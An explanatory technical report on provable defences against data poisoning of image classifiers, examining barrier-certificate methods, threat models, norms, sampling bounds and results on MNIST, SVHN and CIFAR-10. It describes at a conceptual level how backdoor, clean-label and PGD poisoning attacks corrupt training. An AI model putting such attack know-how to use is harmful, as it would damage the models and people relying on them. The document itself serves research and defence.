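# Certifying models against data poisoning without knowing the attack or how much of the data is poisoned

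## What does a certificate against poisoning promise, and what may it assume?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier, for instance, learns from a training set of thousands of images, each with a label such as "7" or "truck". Its developers then measure its accuracy on a test set, a separate batch of labelled images not used in training. An attacker poisons the model by changing some of the training data so that the trained model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoning certificate is a proved limit on the damage. It guarantees that if the attacker changes no more than a given amount of the training data, the model's predictions (or its accuracy) will change by no more than a given amount. The assumption about the attack and the guarantee about the model both vary greatly between certifiers, so a figure such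 as "certified at 0.13" means little without them.

Poisoning attackers have different goals. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades the model on all inputs, from targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. In a third type, backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern (the trigger) to some training images and later to a test image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so the attacker needs some control over the test data as well as the training data.

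Attackers also differ in whether they can change the labels. A clean-label attack alters images but leaves their labels as they were, while a dirty-label attack switches labels too. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a paper on speech systems, notes that clean-label attacks are harder to spot for a person checking the data. They are also more realistic in some settings, such as NIST's example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus tools assign the labels.

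### From tested defences to proofs

Most defences against poisoning are empirical, meaning that researchers tested them against known attacks and found that they worked. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes classifiers that learn to reject poisoned inputs by training on examples made with known attack strategies, and cautions that such a defence may not work against a novel attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) had already argued, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, that the space of possible attacks is practically unlimited, so success against known attacks does not prove that a defence will stop a new one. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, give the same reason for seeking proofs.

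Any attack that someone carries out gives a lower bound on the worst damage a permitted attack could do, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues computed both for a simple linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, protected by a filter that discards training images far from the average of their class. They let the attacker add poisoned images equal in number to 30% of the clean ones. No attack they tried pushed the test error above 4%, and their certificate gave an upper bound of 7%. The true worst case lies between the two bounds, provided that two approximations hold: the loss on the clean training data must be close to the loss on new data, and the filter must not distort the clean data much.

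That ceiling also depended on an idealised filter that knew the true class averages. A real defender has to estimate them from data that the attacker has already poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a filter that used such estimates and, with the same 30% of added images, drove the error to 40%. The 7% proof was still correct, but it covered a different defence from the one a practitioner could deploy, which is the most common way for a certificate to mislead.

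A prediction may be safe even if it has no certificate. A certifier is sound if it certifies only predictions that no permitted attack could change, and complete if it certifies all such predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) points out that earlier certifiers for neural networks are incomplete because they replace the exact calculation with a looser and easier one.

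### What the attacker may change

A threat model is a description of what the attacker may do. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, define it by how many training examples change, how much each image changes, whether labels change, and how much the test image changes. The poisoned fraction, ρ, is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed. The perturbation budget, δ, is the largest change allowed to any one poisoned image.

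Certifiers differ considerably on these axes. Gosch and colleagues work mainly with networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, where the input is a node's features instead of an image. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, learn a boundary between safe and unsafe models from thousands of poisoned training runs.

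| Work | Training examples changed | Size of each change | Labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | a stated fraction, all of them added | anything the filter lets through | the attacker chooses | unchanged |
| Gosch and colleagues | a stated fraction | at most δ | unchanged | unchanged, or moved by at most δ for backdoors |
| Taheri and colleagues, training-time version | an unknown fraction | at most δ | unchanged | unchanged |
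| Rose and Oprea | at most a stated number | at most a stated distance, or no limit | unchanged or changed | unchanged or moved by at most a stated distance |

Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add examples but not alter existing ones, reasoning that altering them would first require a break-in. Rose and Oprea let the attacker replace examples but not insert or delete any. Neither guarantee implies the other, even when the number of poisoned examples is the same.

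A threat model may also state what the attacker knows. Certifiers usually assume the worst case. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all the clean data, since a defence that relies on secrecy tends to fail once the attacker learns the secret.

### Norms, images and pixels

To limit how far an image moves, one needs a way to measure the change. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and the change is the list of differences v₁, v₂, …, v_d between the poisoned image and the original. Three measures, or norms, are common:

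- ℓ0 is the number of values that differ at all.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign.

For example, an attacker might change an image of four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), by brightening one pixel by 0.3, darkening another by 0.4 and leaving the other two unchanged. The ℓ0 size of the change is 2, the ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.4.

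Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable, but some can be converted. If no value in an image moves by more than b, the ℓ2 distance is at most b√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Neither kind of budget can be usefully converted to ℓ0, because a change too faint to see can still alter every pixel. Changes also add up across the training set. When m images each move by δ in ℓ2, the training set moves by δ√m. With a budget of 0.92 per image, a hundred poisoned images give a total of 9.2, and ten thousand give 92. If a certifier limits the total change rather than the change per image, its guarantee no longer applies once enough images are poisoned to exceed that limit.

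Most certificates for images come with results on three standard datasets, MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The images are grey and 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. MNIST is very easy, and a small neural network gets about 99% of the test images right. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. It is harder than MNIST because the digits are often blurred or have neighbouring digits at the edge of the image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It is the hardest of the three, and good accuracy on it takes a larger network. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are both in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

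Taheri and colleagues report, among other budgets, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.13 on MNIST and an ℓ2 budget of 0.92 on SVHN. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, and an ordinary image file has 255 steps between black and white, the MNIST budget allows every pixel to shift by about 33 grey levels. This would be visible, but the digit would still be easy to read. The SVHN budget, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, allows a shift of 0.92/√3,072 ≈ 0.017, or about 4 levels, in each, which is hard to see. But an attacker could instead concentrate it on a patch of three by three pixels, where it allows about 45 levels in each colour, or on a single colour value, where it allows about 235.

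So the SVHN budget is smaller, even though its number is larger. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.13 on MNIST permits an ℓ2 change of up to 0.13 × √784 = 3.64, four times the SVHN figure, in an image with a quarter as many values. The conversions to grey levels also depend on the pixel scale. Much training code rescales the pixels first, and if the researchers measure the budget after that step, 0.13 stands for a different number of levels.

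### What a certifier may assume

Apart from the size of the attack, a certifier may make assumptions about the class of model, the kind of attack and the level of contamination. Taheri and colleagues claim to need none of these three assumptions. For each one, the questions are what the user has to supply and what the resulting guarantee covers.

The class of model matters because some proofs depend on the details of how a model is trained. Gosch and colleagues call these white-box certificates, and list earlier ones for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes classifiers. (The term "white-box attacker" means something different, an attacker who knows everything about the system.) Their own certificate for neural networks uses a theory that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has h units, the gap between the theory and the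 network shrinks roughly as (ln h)/√h, with high probability.

Black-box or model-agnostic certificates don't rely on a model's internal structure, so they hold for a broad class of learners. Most of them combine many trained models into a new classifier, for instance by having the models vote, and the guarantee covers the combined classifier. A developer with one finished network therefore cannot apply such a certificate to it. Taheri and colleagues instead aim to certify a single training procedure as it stands.

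A certificate may cover only changed labels, only changed images, both together, or arbitrary insertions and deletions as well. Some cover only one fixed backdoor pattern. When Taheri and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the attack, they mean that the guarantee does not depend on which algorithm produces the poisoned images. The threat model still excludes attackers who flip labels or move even one image further than δ, so the certificate guarantees nothing against them.

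The level of contamination is the subtlest of the three because it can play different roles in a certificate. It can be an input, as when Steinhardt and colleagues fix a poisoned fraction and compute a ceiling on the error for that fraction. Someone who has no idea how much of the data is poisoned can only compute the ceiling for several fractions and see where it becomes intolerable. It can also be an output, as in a voting defence, which uses the margin of the vote on a test image to work out how many training examples an attacker would have to change to overturn it. The user need not guess the contamination in advance, but the guarantee still holds only up to a definite number of changed examples. This limit is called a certified radius, which is the largest attack that a certificate covers, whether measured in number of images or in size of change.

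Finally, a certificate can leave out the level of contamination. Taheri and colleagues say that theirs does. They treat the poisoned fraction as an unknown between 0 and 1 and certify only a budget δ per image. But their algorithm needs a poisoned fraction as an input to generate the poisoned training sets it learns from, and each of their training-time experiments fixes one, from 0.1 up to 1. Fixing it at 1 need not be a limitation, because an attacker who may change every image may also leave most of them alone, so a proof against all such attackers would cover every smaller fraction. However, training runs with a tenth of the images poisoned provide no direct evidence about an attacker who changes half of them.

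### What kind of guarantee

A proof against all attackers is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it holds for every attack inside the threat model. The certificates of Gosch and colleagues aim to show that no permitted change to the training features alters the prediction for a covered test node. A guarantee over sampled attacks is weaker. It holds for all but a share ε of the attacks drawn from a stated distribution, with confidence 1−β, where β is the chance that the sample was misleading. For the MNIST budget of 0.13, Taheri and colleagues report ε = 0.005 at a confidence of 99.99%. Suppose an attacker has a thousand possible attacks, all equally likely under the distribution, and exactly one works. The guarantee is then true, because only 0.1% of attacks violate it and ε allows 0.5%, but an attacker who searches for the one that works will still succeed.

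The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic certificates is easy to confuse with this one. A voting defence that splits the training set into fixed, separate parts can count its votes exactly, so its certificate is deterministic. Rose and Oprea train on random samples of the data with random noise added, so they have to estimate the outcome of the vote from a finite number of models (10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10). They accept a 0.001 chance that the estimate is wrong. That chance comes from the defender's own random draws, which an attacker cannot exploit, and if the estimate is right, the guarantee covers every permitted attack. The certificate of Taheri and colleagues is also probabilistic, but part of the chance concerns the attacks themselves, and a determined attacker can exploit that part.

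Certificates also differ in what they protect. A pointwise certificate covers the prediction on one test example, guaranteeing, for instance, that an image keeps its label "7" whatever the attacker does within the limits. Taheri and colleagues instead certify that accuracy on the whole test set falls by no more than a chosen tolerance. They consider the pointwise character of earlier certificates a weakness. It seems to us at most a mild one, since pointwise certificates can be combined into a bound on accuracy. If 7,000 of 10,000 test images are correctly classified and certified against the same threat model, then accuracy under any single permitted attack is at least 70%. Pointwise certificates cannot be derived from a bound on accuracy, however. A guarantee that accuracy falls by at most five percentage points allows 500 more mistakes among 10,000 images, and the attacker may choose which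 images. Such a guarantee is good enough against an attacker who wants to ruin the model in general, but it does not protect the one image that a targeted attacker cares about.

Either route leads to a certified accuracy, the accuracy on test data that a certificate guarantees under an attack of stated size. The baseline for this figure is a classifier that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer, which makes it immune to poisoning. It scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, 11% on MNIST, nearly 20% on SVHN (where the digit 1 is over-represented), and about 50% on the two-class versions of these datasets that some papers use. A certified accuracy below these levels is still a valid guarantee, but always giving the same answer would guarantee a higher accuracy.

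## How can a guarantee be built from poisoned training runs?

Taheri and colleagues borrow their method from control engineering, where barrier certificates are a standard way to prove that a machine stays safe. For example, an engineer who wants to show that a chemical reactor never overheats can't simulate every possible sequence of disturbances. Instead, the engineer looks for a function of the reactor's state that starts at or below zero, can never rise above zero from there, and is positive whenever the reactor is too hot. If such a function exists, the reactor cannot overheat, and the engineer doesn't need to calculate how the reactor's state changes over time. Researchers first developed barrier certificates for systems without randomness and later extended them to random ones, as Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) recount in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time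 Stochastic Systems*.

The work on poisoning has developed in the same way. In December 2025, Taheri and colleagues posted a method whose conditions contain no random term. The same four researchers published the journal version, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (2026), in the IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems. Two of them, Taheri and Zamani (2026), presented a version for random training, *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

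### Training as a path

A neural network contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The networks in these experiments have between about 0.6 million and 11 million of them. Taheri and colleagues write the whole list as θ and treat it as the position of a moving point. Training starts at a random position θ(0), and each update moves the point a little:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), D(t))

Here D(t) is the batch of training images used at step t, and f is the update rule. In gradient descent, for example, f shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the network's error on the batch. An attacker cannot change the parameters directly but can influence them at every step by changing the images in D(t).

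Taheri and colleagues call model parameters θ safe if the model's test accuracy is no more than a tolerance α below that of a model trained on clean data. If the clean model scores 95% and α is five percentage points, every θ that scores at least 90% is safe. A developer who has no clean data to train on can use a required accuracy instead of the clean model's score.

### The barrier conditions

A barrier certificate for training is a function B that turns any θ into a single number and satisfies three conditions for some budget δ:

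- **Start:** B(θ) ≤ 0 for every θ at which training can begin.
- **Separation:** B(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ.
- **Step:** if B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is still ≤ 0 after one more update, for every poisoned training set in which no image has moved by more than δ.

Suppose such a B exists. The start condition ensures that training begins with B ≤ 0, and by induction, the step condition keeps B ≤ 0 through to the final parameters. Since B is positive at every unsafe θ, the final model cannot be unsafe, so its accuracy has fallen by at most α. This proof applies to any attack algorithm and any number of poisoned images, as long as each image stays within the budget.

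In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, which estimates the average of some numbers. The clean numbers average 5. Each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards m, the average of the (possibly poisoned) training data, so θ(t+1) = 0.9θ(t) + 0.1m. θ starts between 4.5 and 5.5, and it is safe if it lies within 1 of the clean average.

Let B(θ) = |θ − 5| − 1, which is at most −0.5 at the start and positive at every unsafe θ. If the attacker moves no number by more than δ, then m is at most δ away from 5, so an update from a safe θ gives a new θ at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × δ away from 5, which is at most 1 when δ ≤ 1. The certified radius is therefore 1, for any length of training and any attack within that radius. This radius is exact, because an attacker who moves every number by 1.1 eventually pushes θ above 6.

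The proof did not use the poisoned fraction, so the certificate has to allow for the worst case, in which the attacker changes every number. If we knew that the attacker could change only a tenth of them, m could move by at most δ/10, and the certified radius would be 10 instead of 1.

The example is easier than real training in one respect, because its model starts out safe. An untrained classifier gets only about 10% of handwritten digits right, so it is unsafe by the standard applied to the final model. The start condition then requires B ≤ 0 at the same parameters where the separation condition requires B > 0, which is impossible. Taheri and colleagues avoid this conflict in their proof by comparing each model with a clean one at the same stage of training. An untrained model is no worse than another untrained model, so it counts as safe. But the safety of θ then depends on when training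 reaches it, which their B can't account for because it depends only on θ.

This looks like a real gap in the theorem as stated, but the fix is simple. In the 2026 version, Taheri and Zamani let B depend on time as well and impose the separation condition only at the end of training.

### Fitting a barrier

A formula for B was easy to guess for the one-parameter model but is impossible to guess for a network with a million parameters. Checking the step condition exactly would also require a formula for the update under every possible attack. Taheri and colleagues instead learn B from examples by training another neural network that takes θ as input and returns one number.

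Taheri and colleagues train one model at each of N evenly spaced budgets, with N ranging from 1,500 to 5,000 in the training-time experiments. Every run starts from new random parameters. An attack poisons a fixed fraction of the training images, changing each by no more than that run's budget, and the model trains to completion. One of the attacks is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts an image in the direction that increases the model's error while keeping the total change within the budget. They report that about 1,000 runs are typically enough to fit a barrier, and that more runs tend to improve it.

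Next they measure each final model's accuracy and label the model safe if its loss of accuracy is at most α. (The longer algorithm in their appendix reverses this inequality, probably because α means a required accuracy in some passages and a permitted loss in others.) If no model is safe, they set the certified radius to zero. If every model is safe, they raise the required accuracy until some fail, because they cannot test the separation condition without unsafe models.

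The labels also give an empirical radius, the largest budget at which the tested attacks did no more than the tolerated damage. The paper's text and algorithm define this radius differently. Suppose the model is safe at a budget of 0.10, unsafe at 0.12 and safe again at 0.14, which can easily happen because training is noisy. The definition in the text requires every smaller budget to be safe too, so the empirical radius is 0.10. The algorithm takes the largest safe budget, 0.14. In either case, the certified radius starts at the empirical radius, and the procedure can only lower it.

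The barrier network then trains on the starting parameters and final parameters of these runs. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has one term for each condition:

- the average of ReLU(B(θ)) over the starting parameters;
- the average of ReLU(−B(θ)) over the unsafe final parameters;
- the average of ReLU(B(f(θ, D))) over all sampled parameters where B(θ) ≤ 0.

ReLU(a) is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, so each term penalises only the examples on the wrong side. An unsafe model with B = −0.3 gets a penalty of 0.3 before averaging, while one with B = 0.3 gets none. Computing the last term requires applying one further update on that run's poisoned data and evaluating B at the result. The set of examples in this term depends on the current B, so it changes as the barrier network trains.

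If the total loss reaches zero, no sampled example violates the conditions. If it hasn't reached zero after a set number of attempts, the researchers lower the candidate radius or add more runs and try again.

A loss of zero on these runs is weak evidence by itself. When a space has more dimensions than there are points in it, a flat boundary can almost always split the points into any two groups. The 4,000 runs give 8,000 starting and final positions, far fewer than the about 1.2 million parameters in the MNIST network that Taheri and colleagues use. Even a linear B could therefore separate the starting parameters from the unsafe ones if the labels "safe" and "unsafe" had been assigned at random. The evidence has to come from runs that were not used to fit B.

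### Testing it on fresh runs

Taheri and colleagues keep the fitted B fixed and generate N̂ new poisoned runs in the same way as before. They then compute a margin η, the largest of these values: B at the new starting parameters, −B at the new unsafe parameters, and B after one more update from any sampled θ where B ≤ 0. If η is negative, the new runs satisfy every condition by at least |η|. If η is positive, at least one run violates a condition, so they lower the radius and repeat the procedure.

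For the MNIST budget of 0.13, the margin is −0.01. Only its sign matters, because multiplying B by 100 would make the margin −1 without changing which models fall on which side.

This test is a sampled version of a much stronger one. If η were negative over all possible parameters and all permitted attacks, the conditions would hold everywhere and the certificate would be a worst-case guarantee. Taheri and colleagues call that problem intractable and settle for conditions that hold with probability at least 1−ε under the distribution that generates the runs. This approach, called scenario optimisation, checks a finite random sample of constraints instead of infinitely many. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023) had already combined scenario optimisation with barriers for control systems whose behaviour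 is unknown.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of fresh runs determines how small ε can be. Suppose that more than a share ε of all the runs the procedure could generate would violate a condition. A single random run then passes with probability below 1−ε. If the runs are independent, all N̂ of them pass with probability below (1−ε)^N̂. To keep the chance of being fooled in this way to at most β, it is enough that

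(1−ε)^N̂ ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives N̂ × ln(1−ε) ≤ ln β. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1−ε) reverses the inequality:

N̂ ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε)

Taheri and colleagues use 99.99% confidence, so β is 0.0001. Since ln 0.0001 is about −9.21 and ln(1−ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, ε is roughly 9.2 divided by the number of runs. This makes ε about 0.005 with 1,800 runs, as in the MNIST result, and about 0.045 with 200 runs, the fewest in their experiments.

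| Fresh runs (N̂) | Smallest ε at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.045 |
| 600 | 0.015 |
| 1,800 | 0.005 |
| 9,206 | 0.001 |
| 92,099 | 0.0001 |

Raising confidence by lowering β from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million only doubles the number of runs. Reducing ε requires many more runs, because the number grows in proportion to 1/ε. Taheri and colleagues never use more than 2,500 fresh runs, so their smallest ε is a little under 0.004.

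The formula is the same for a small network as for one with 11 million parameters, because B is already fixed when the fresh runs arrive and only η remains to be found. Wu and colleagues quote a more general bound, in which a problem with m unknowns requires ε to be at least (2/N̂) × (ln(1/β) + m). Under that bound, a certifier that chose 10,000 numbers using the same runs it tested on would need about four million runs for an ε of 0.005. The bound also assumes a convex problem, which fitting a neural network is not. Fitting on one set of runs and testing on another avoids both difficulties.

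The reported ε is somewhat too low because N̂ should count only runs with budgets inside the certified radius. The algorithm in the appendix draws all the fresh runs from the full range of budgets before the radius is settled, then applies the constraints to those within the radius. If half the 1,800 runs had budgets outside the radius, 900 would remain and ε would be about 0.010.

A procedure that tries one radius after another also gets several chances to pass by luck. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier data-driven certifier that used the same β at several stages. The usual remedy is to divide β by the number of attempts. For twenty attempts with 1,800 runs, this raises ε only from 0.0051 to 0.0068.

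A more serious question is what the barrier contributes, since someone with 1,800 fresh runs could skip B and check the accuracy of the final models. If none had lost more than α, the same formula would show, with 99.99% confidence, that at most about 0.5% of such runs do.

This direct check is also stricter. The sample contains only the first and last parameters of each run, so the sampled test never checks the step condition in between. A new run within the radius could therefore satisfy every sampled constraint and still end in an unsafe model, as long as B is positive there. If B were negative at all barely trained models and positive at all fully trained ones, it would pass regardless of the poisoning. The induction proof rules out such a function because some update must take B above zero, but the sample contains no such update. The fitted barriers may not behave this way, but the test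 cannot exclude it. A barrier is strong because of the exact conditions, as in the one-parameter example, and the sampled version loses most of that strength.

The method requires a lot of computation, as Taheri and colleagues acknowledge. Their MNIST experiment took 4,000 runs for fitting and 1,800 for testing, and they list a run time of 53 minutes on a laptop. If that includes the training, each of the 5,800 models took about half a second, which is very short for a network and training set of this size. Either the figure leaves out most of the training or the runs were much shorter than usual. A developer would need to know which, since the certificate applies only to the training procedure that produced the sampled runs.

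### When training is random

Two training runs on identical data usually end at different parameters, because the software shuffles the images and often adds other random steps. Read strictly, the step condition requires B to stay at or below zero under every possible shuffle, so even one rare order that violates it would invalidate the certificate. Taheri and Zamani argue that earlier certifiers often overlook this randomness. They include it in the update, which becomes θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), D(t), w(t)), where w(t) is the random choices at step t. They then bound the probability of an unsafe final model instead of ruling one out.

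Let λ be the required probability of a safe outcome and T the last step of training. The barrier B(θ, t) now depends on time, and Taheri and Zamani state its conditions as follows:

- **Start:** B(θ, 0) ≤ 1−λ for every θ at which training can begin.
- **Separation:** B(θ, T) ≥ 1 for every unsafe θ.
- **Step:** from any θ at time t−1, the average value of B at time t, taken over the random choices in the update, is no higher than B(θ, t−1). This must hold for every poisoning within the budget δ.

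B must also never be negative. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* describes the conventional barrier for random systems as a non-negative function whose expected value does not increase.

The bound on the probability of an unsafe model follows from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and is at least 1 with probability p, then its average is at least p, because the cases where it reaches 1 contribute at least p and the others cannot subtract anything. Turned around, the probability that B is at least 1 can be no greater than the average of B. By the step condition, the average of B never rises during training, so at the end it is still at most its starting value:

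P(final model unsafe) ≤ P(B(θ(T), T) ≥ 1) ≤ E[B(θ(T), T)] ≤ E[B(θ(0), 0)] ≤ 1−λ

where P is a probability and E an average. If B starts at 0.05 or less, at most 5% of training runs end with an unsafe model. Gambling works the same way: someone who starts with £5, cannot borrow and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £100.

The guarantee depends on the ban on borrowing, which keeps B from going negative. Without it, B could end at 1 in nine runs out of ten and at −9 in the tenth. Its average would be zero, even though 90% of the final models could be unsafe.

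Making B depend on time also resolves the conflict over untrained models. B can be low for these models at time 0, when the start condition applies, and high at time T, when the separation condition applies and a model that is still useless counts as unsafe.

The probability λ covers only the randomness of training. If the conditions held exactly, at least a share λ of training runs would end safely under every permitted attack. But Taheri and Zamani again represent B with a neural network and check it by scenario optimisation, so the guarantee also depends on ε and β. It therefore allows for three kinds of failure: 1−λ for an unlucky training run, ε for cases in which the barrier conditions do not hold, and β for a misleading sample.

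Testing the step condition is also harder than before, because it concerns an average and a single update from θ gives only one random value of B. For other unknown systems, Wu and colleagues estimate the average by drawing many random disturbances for each sampled state, and they bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. If B stays between 0 and 1, about 1,800 repeated updates from the same θ are enough to rule out, with 99.99% confidence, an underestimate of more than 0.05. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes about 46,000 updates.

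These errors also accumulate. If the true average could be rising by 0.05 at each step, the bound on the probability of an unsafe model would rise by as much and be worthless after twenty steps. Training a network usually takes thousands. Wu and colleagues consider guarantees over many steps generally infeasible for unknown random systems without prior knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the system's response can change. They certify a single step and repeat the assessment while the system runs.

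## What budgets does this method report on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10?

Taheri and colleagues ran 13 experiments with poisoned training data: four on MNIST, six on SVHN and three on CIFAR-10. Seven more experiments concern changed test images. They used three kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats an image as a list of numbers and connects every number to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so it can detect the same stroke or edge wherever it appears. ResNet-18 is a deeper CNN with about 11 million parameters, the largest network in the experiments.

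Some networks learn by gradient descent on the whole training set (GD), others by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch at each step. The rest use Adam, which also adapts the step size for each parameter. The confidence is 99.99% in every experiment.

The poisoned images come from either projected gradient descent (PGD), a backdoor attack or the clean-label bullseye polytope attack. The researchers poisoned between 80% and 100% of the training images in the eight PGD experiments, and between 10% and 30% in the other five. They chose the very high fractions partly as a stress test and partly to emphasise that the fraction does not appear in the certificate. No two experiments differ only in this fraction, so the results do not show how much the radius depends on it.

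### The main results

Taheri and colleagues give exact radii for four of the 13 experiments, each at two levels of accuracy, and plot the others as curves. The ratio column, calculated for this report, is the certified radius divided by the empirical radius.

| Dataset and network | Attack (poisoned fraction) | Norm | Certified accuracy | Certified radius | Empirical radius | Ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
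| MNIST, CNN | PGD (1) | ℓ∞ | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 93% | 0.005 |
| MNIST, CNN | PGD (1) | ℓ∞ | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 89% | 0.005 |
| SVHN, ResNet | PGD (0.9) | ℓ2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 76% | 0.013 |
| SVHN, ResNet | PGD (0.9) | ℓ2 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.0 | 84% | 0.013 |
| SVHN, MLP | backdoor (0.1) | ℓ∞ | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 92% | 0.006 |
| SVHN, MLP | backdoor (0.1) | ℓ∞ | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 91% | 0.006 |
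| CIFAR-10, ResNet | bullseye polytope (0.2) | ℓ2 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 85% | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | bullseye polytope (0.2) | ℓ2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 81% | 0.015 |

The researchers set the certified accuracy in this table as a target, equal to the clean model's accuracy minus the tolerance α. They do not state the clean accuracies, so the tolerances are unknown, but some must be large. On MNIST, a target of 90% would let the error rate rise from the usual 1% or so to 10%. The 60% targets on SVHN and CIFAR-10 allow an error rate of 40%.

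The permitted changes also vary greatly in size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ radius of 0.23 for the SVHN MLP allows every colour value to shift by about 59 of the 255 levels, which is plainly visible. The ℓ2 radius of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 allows a shift of only about 2 levels if the change is spread evenly over an image.

The network, attack and poisoned fraction change along with the dataset, so the table can't be used to rank the datasets. The training-time experiments measure accuracy on unaltered test images, where a backdoored model behaves normally, so a large radius in the backdoor rows is little evidence of whether the backdoor works.

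### When the two radii lie close together

The certified radius is between 76% and 93% of the empirical radius. Since the search starts at the empirical radius, this ratio shows how far the search lowered the radius before a barrier passed the test. It does not measure how close either radius is to the true one, which depends on how strong the tested attacks are. Because the radii are small and rounded to two decimal places, a certified radius of 0.13 and an empirical radius of 0.14 could have any ratio from 86% to 100%.

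According to Taheri and colleagues, the certified and empirical radii are close when the model's accuracy falls smoothly as the budget grows. If accuracy fluctuates, safe and unsafe models occur at similar budgets, and a barrier that separates the models it was fitted to is less likely to separate new ones. The procedure then has to lower the certified radius. Noise can also raise the empirical radius as their algorithm computes it, since a single lucky run at a high budget would widen the gap between the radii without changing the barrier.

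They add that certificates are sometimes closer on harder datasets, because these require stronger networks, whose accuracy degrades more smoothly. The table doesn't support this, since the ratios are 76% to 85% for ResNet-18, the strongest network, and 89% to 93% for the smaller networks. But all the ResNet rows use ℓ2 and all the others use ℓ∞, so the norm could explain the difference.

In some plots, the measured accuracy of the poisoned models falls below the certified accuracy, which appears to contradict the certificate. Taheri and colleagues attribute this to drawing the certified curve through too few points. For an MNIST MLP, the discrepancy disappears when they certify 20 accuracy targets instead of 10.

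This explanation is plausible. The MNIST CNN, for example, is certified for 90% accuracy up to a budget of 0.13 and for 80% up to 0.16. A straight line between these points gives 85% at 0.145, but the certificates guarantee only 80% there. Drawing the curve as a staircase would avoid the problem.

Some curves also have flat stretches, where the radius stays the same even though the target accuracy falls. When certification fails at a lower target, Taheri and colleagues reuse the last radius that passed at a higher one. This is cautious, since any model that keeps 80% accuracy also keeps 60%.

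### Why ε is larger on the harder datasets

On MNIST, ε is at most 0.006. It rises to between 0.006 and 0.013 on SVHN, and to between 0.015 and 0.045 on CIFAR-10. (For the SVHN ResNet, Taheri and colleagues give 0.013 in one table and 0.015 in another, but their formula yields 0.013 for its 700 fresh runs.)

ε is larger on CIFAR-10 because training a network takes longer there, so the researchers did only 200 to 600 fresh runs, compared with 1,500 to 2,500 on MNIST. Since ε depends only on the number of fresh runs and the confidence, its larger value is not evidence that the CIFAR-10 networks are less robust.

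### The comparison with RAB

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor defence that trains many models on noisy copies of the training data and combines their predictions by vote. Taheri and colleagues compare its certified radii with their own under backdoor attacks. RAB's guarantee is worst-case, apart from a 0.001 chance of error in estimating the vote, whereas the barrier certificate is a guarantee over sampled attacks. A larger radius therefore does not by itself mean better protection.

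| Dataset (poisoned fraction) | Norm | Certified accuracy | Empirical radius | RAB | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.15) | ℓ∞ | 0.90 | 0.08 | none | 0.08 |
| MNIST (0.15) | ℓ∞ | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| MNIST (0.15) | ℓ∞ | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| SVHN (0.1) | ℓ2 | 0.80 | 0.09 | none | 0.06 |
| SVHN (0.1) | ℓ2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (0.1) | ℓ2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
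| CIFAR-10 (0.1) | ℓ∞ | 0.50 | 0.05 | none | 0.04 |
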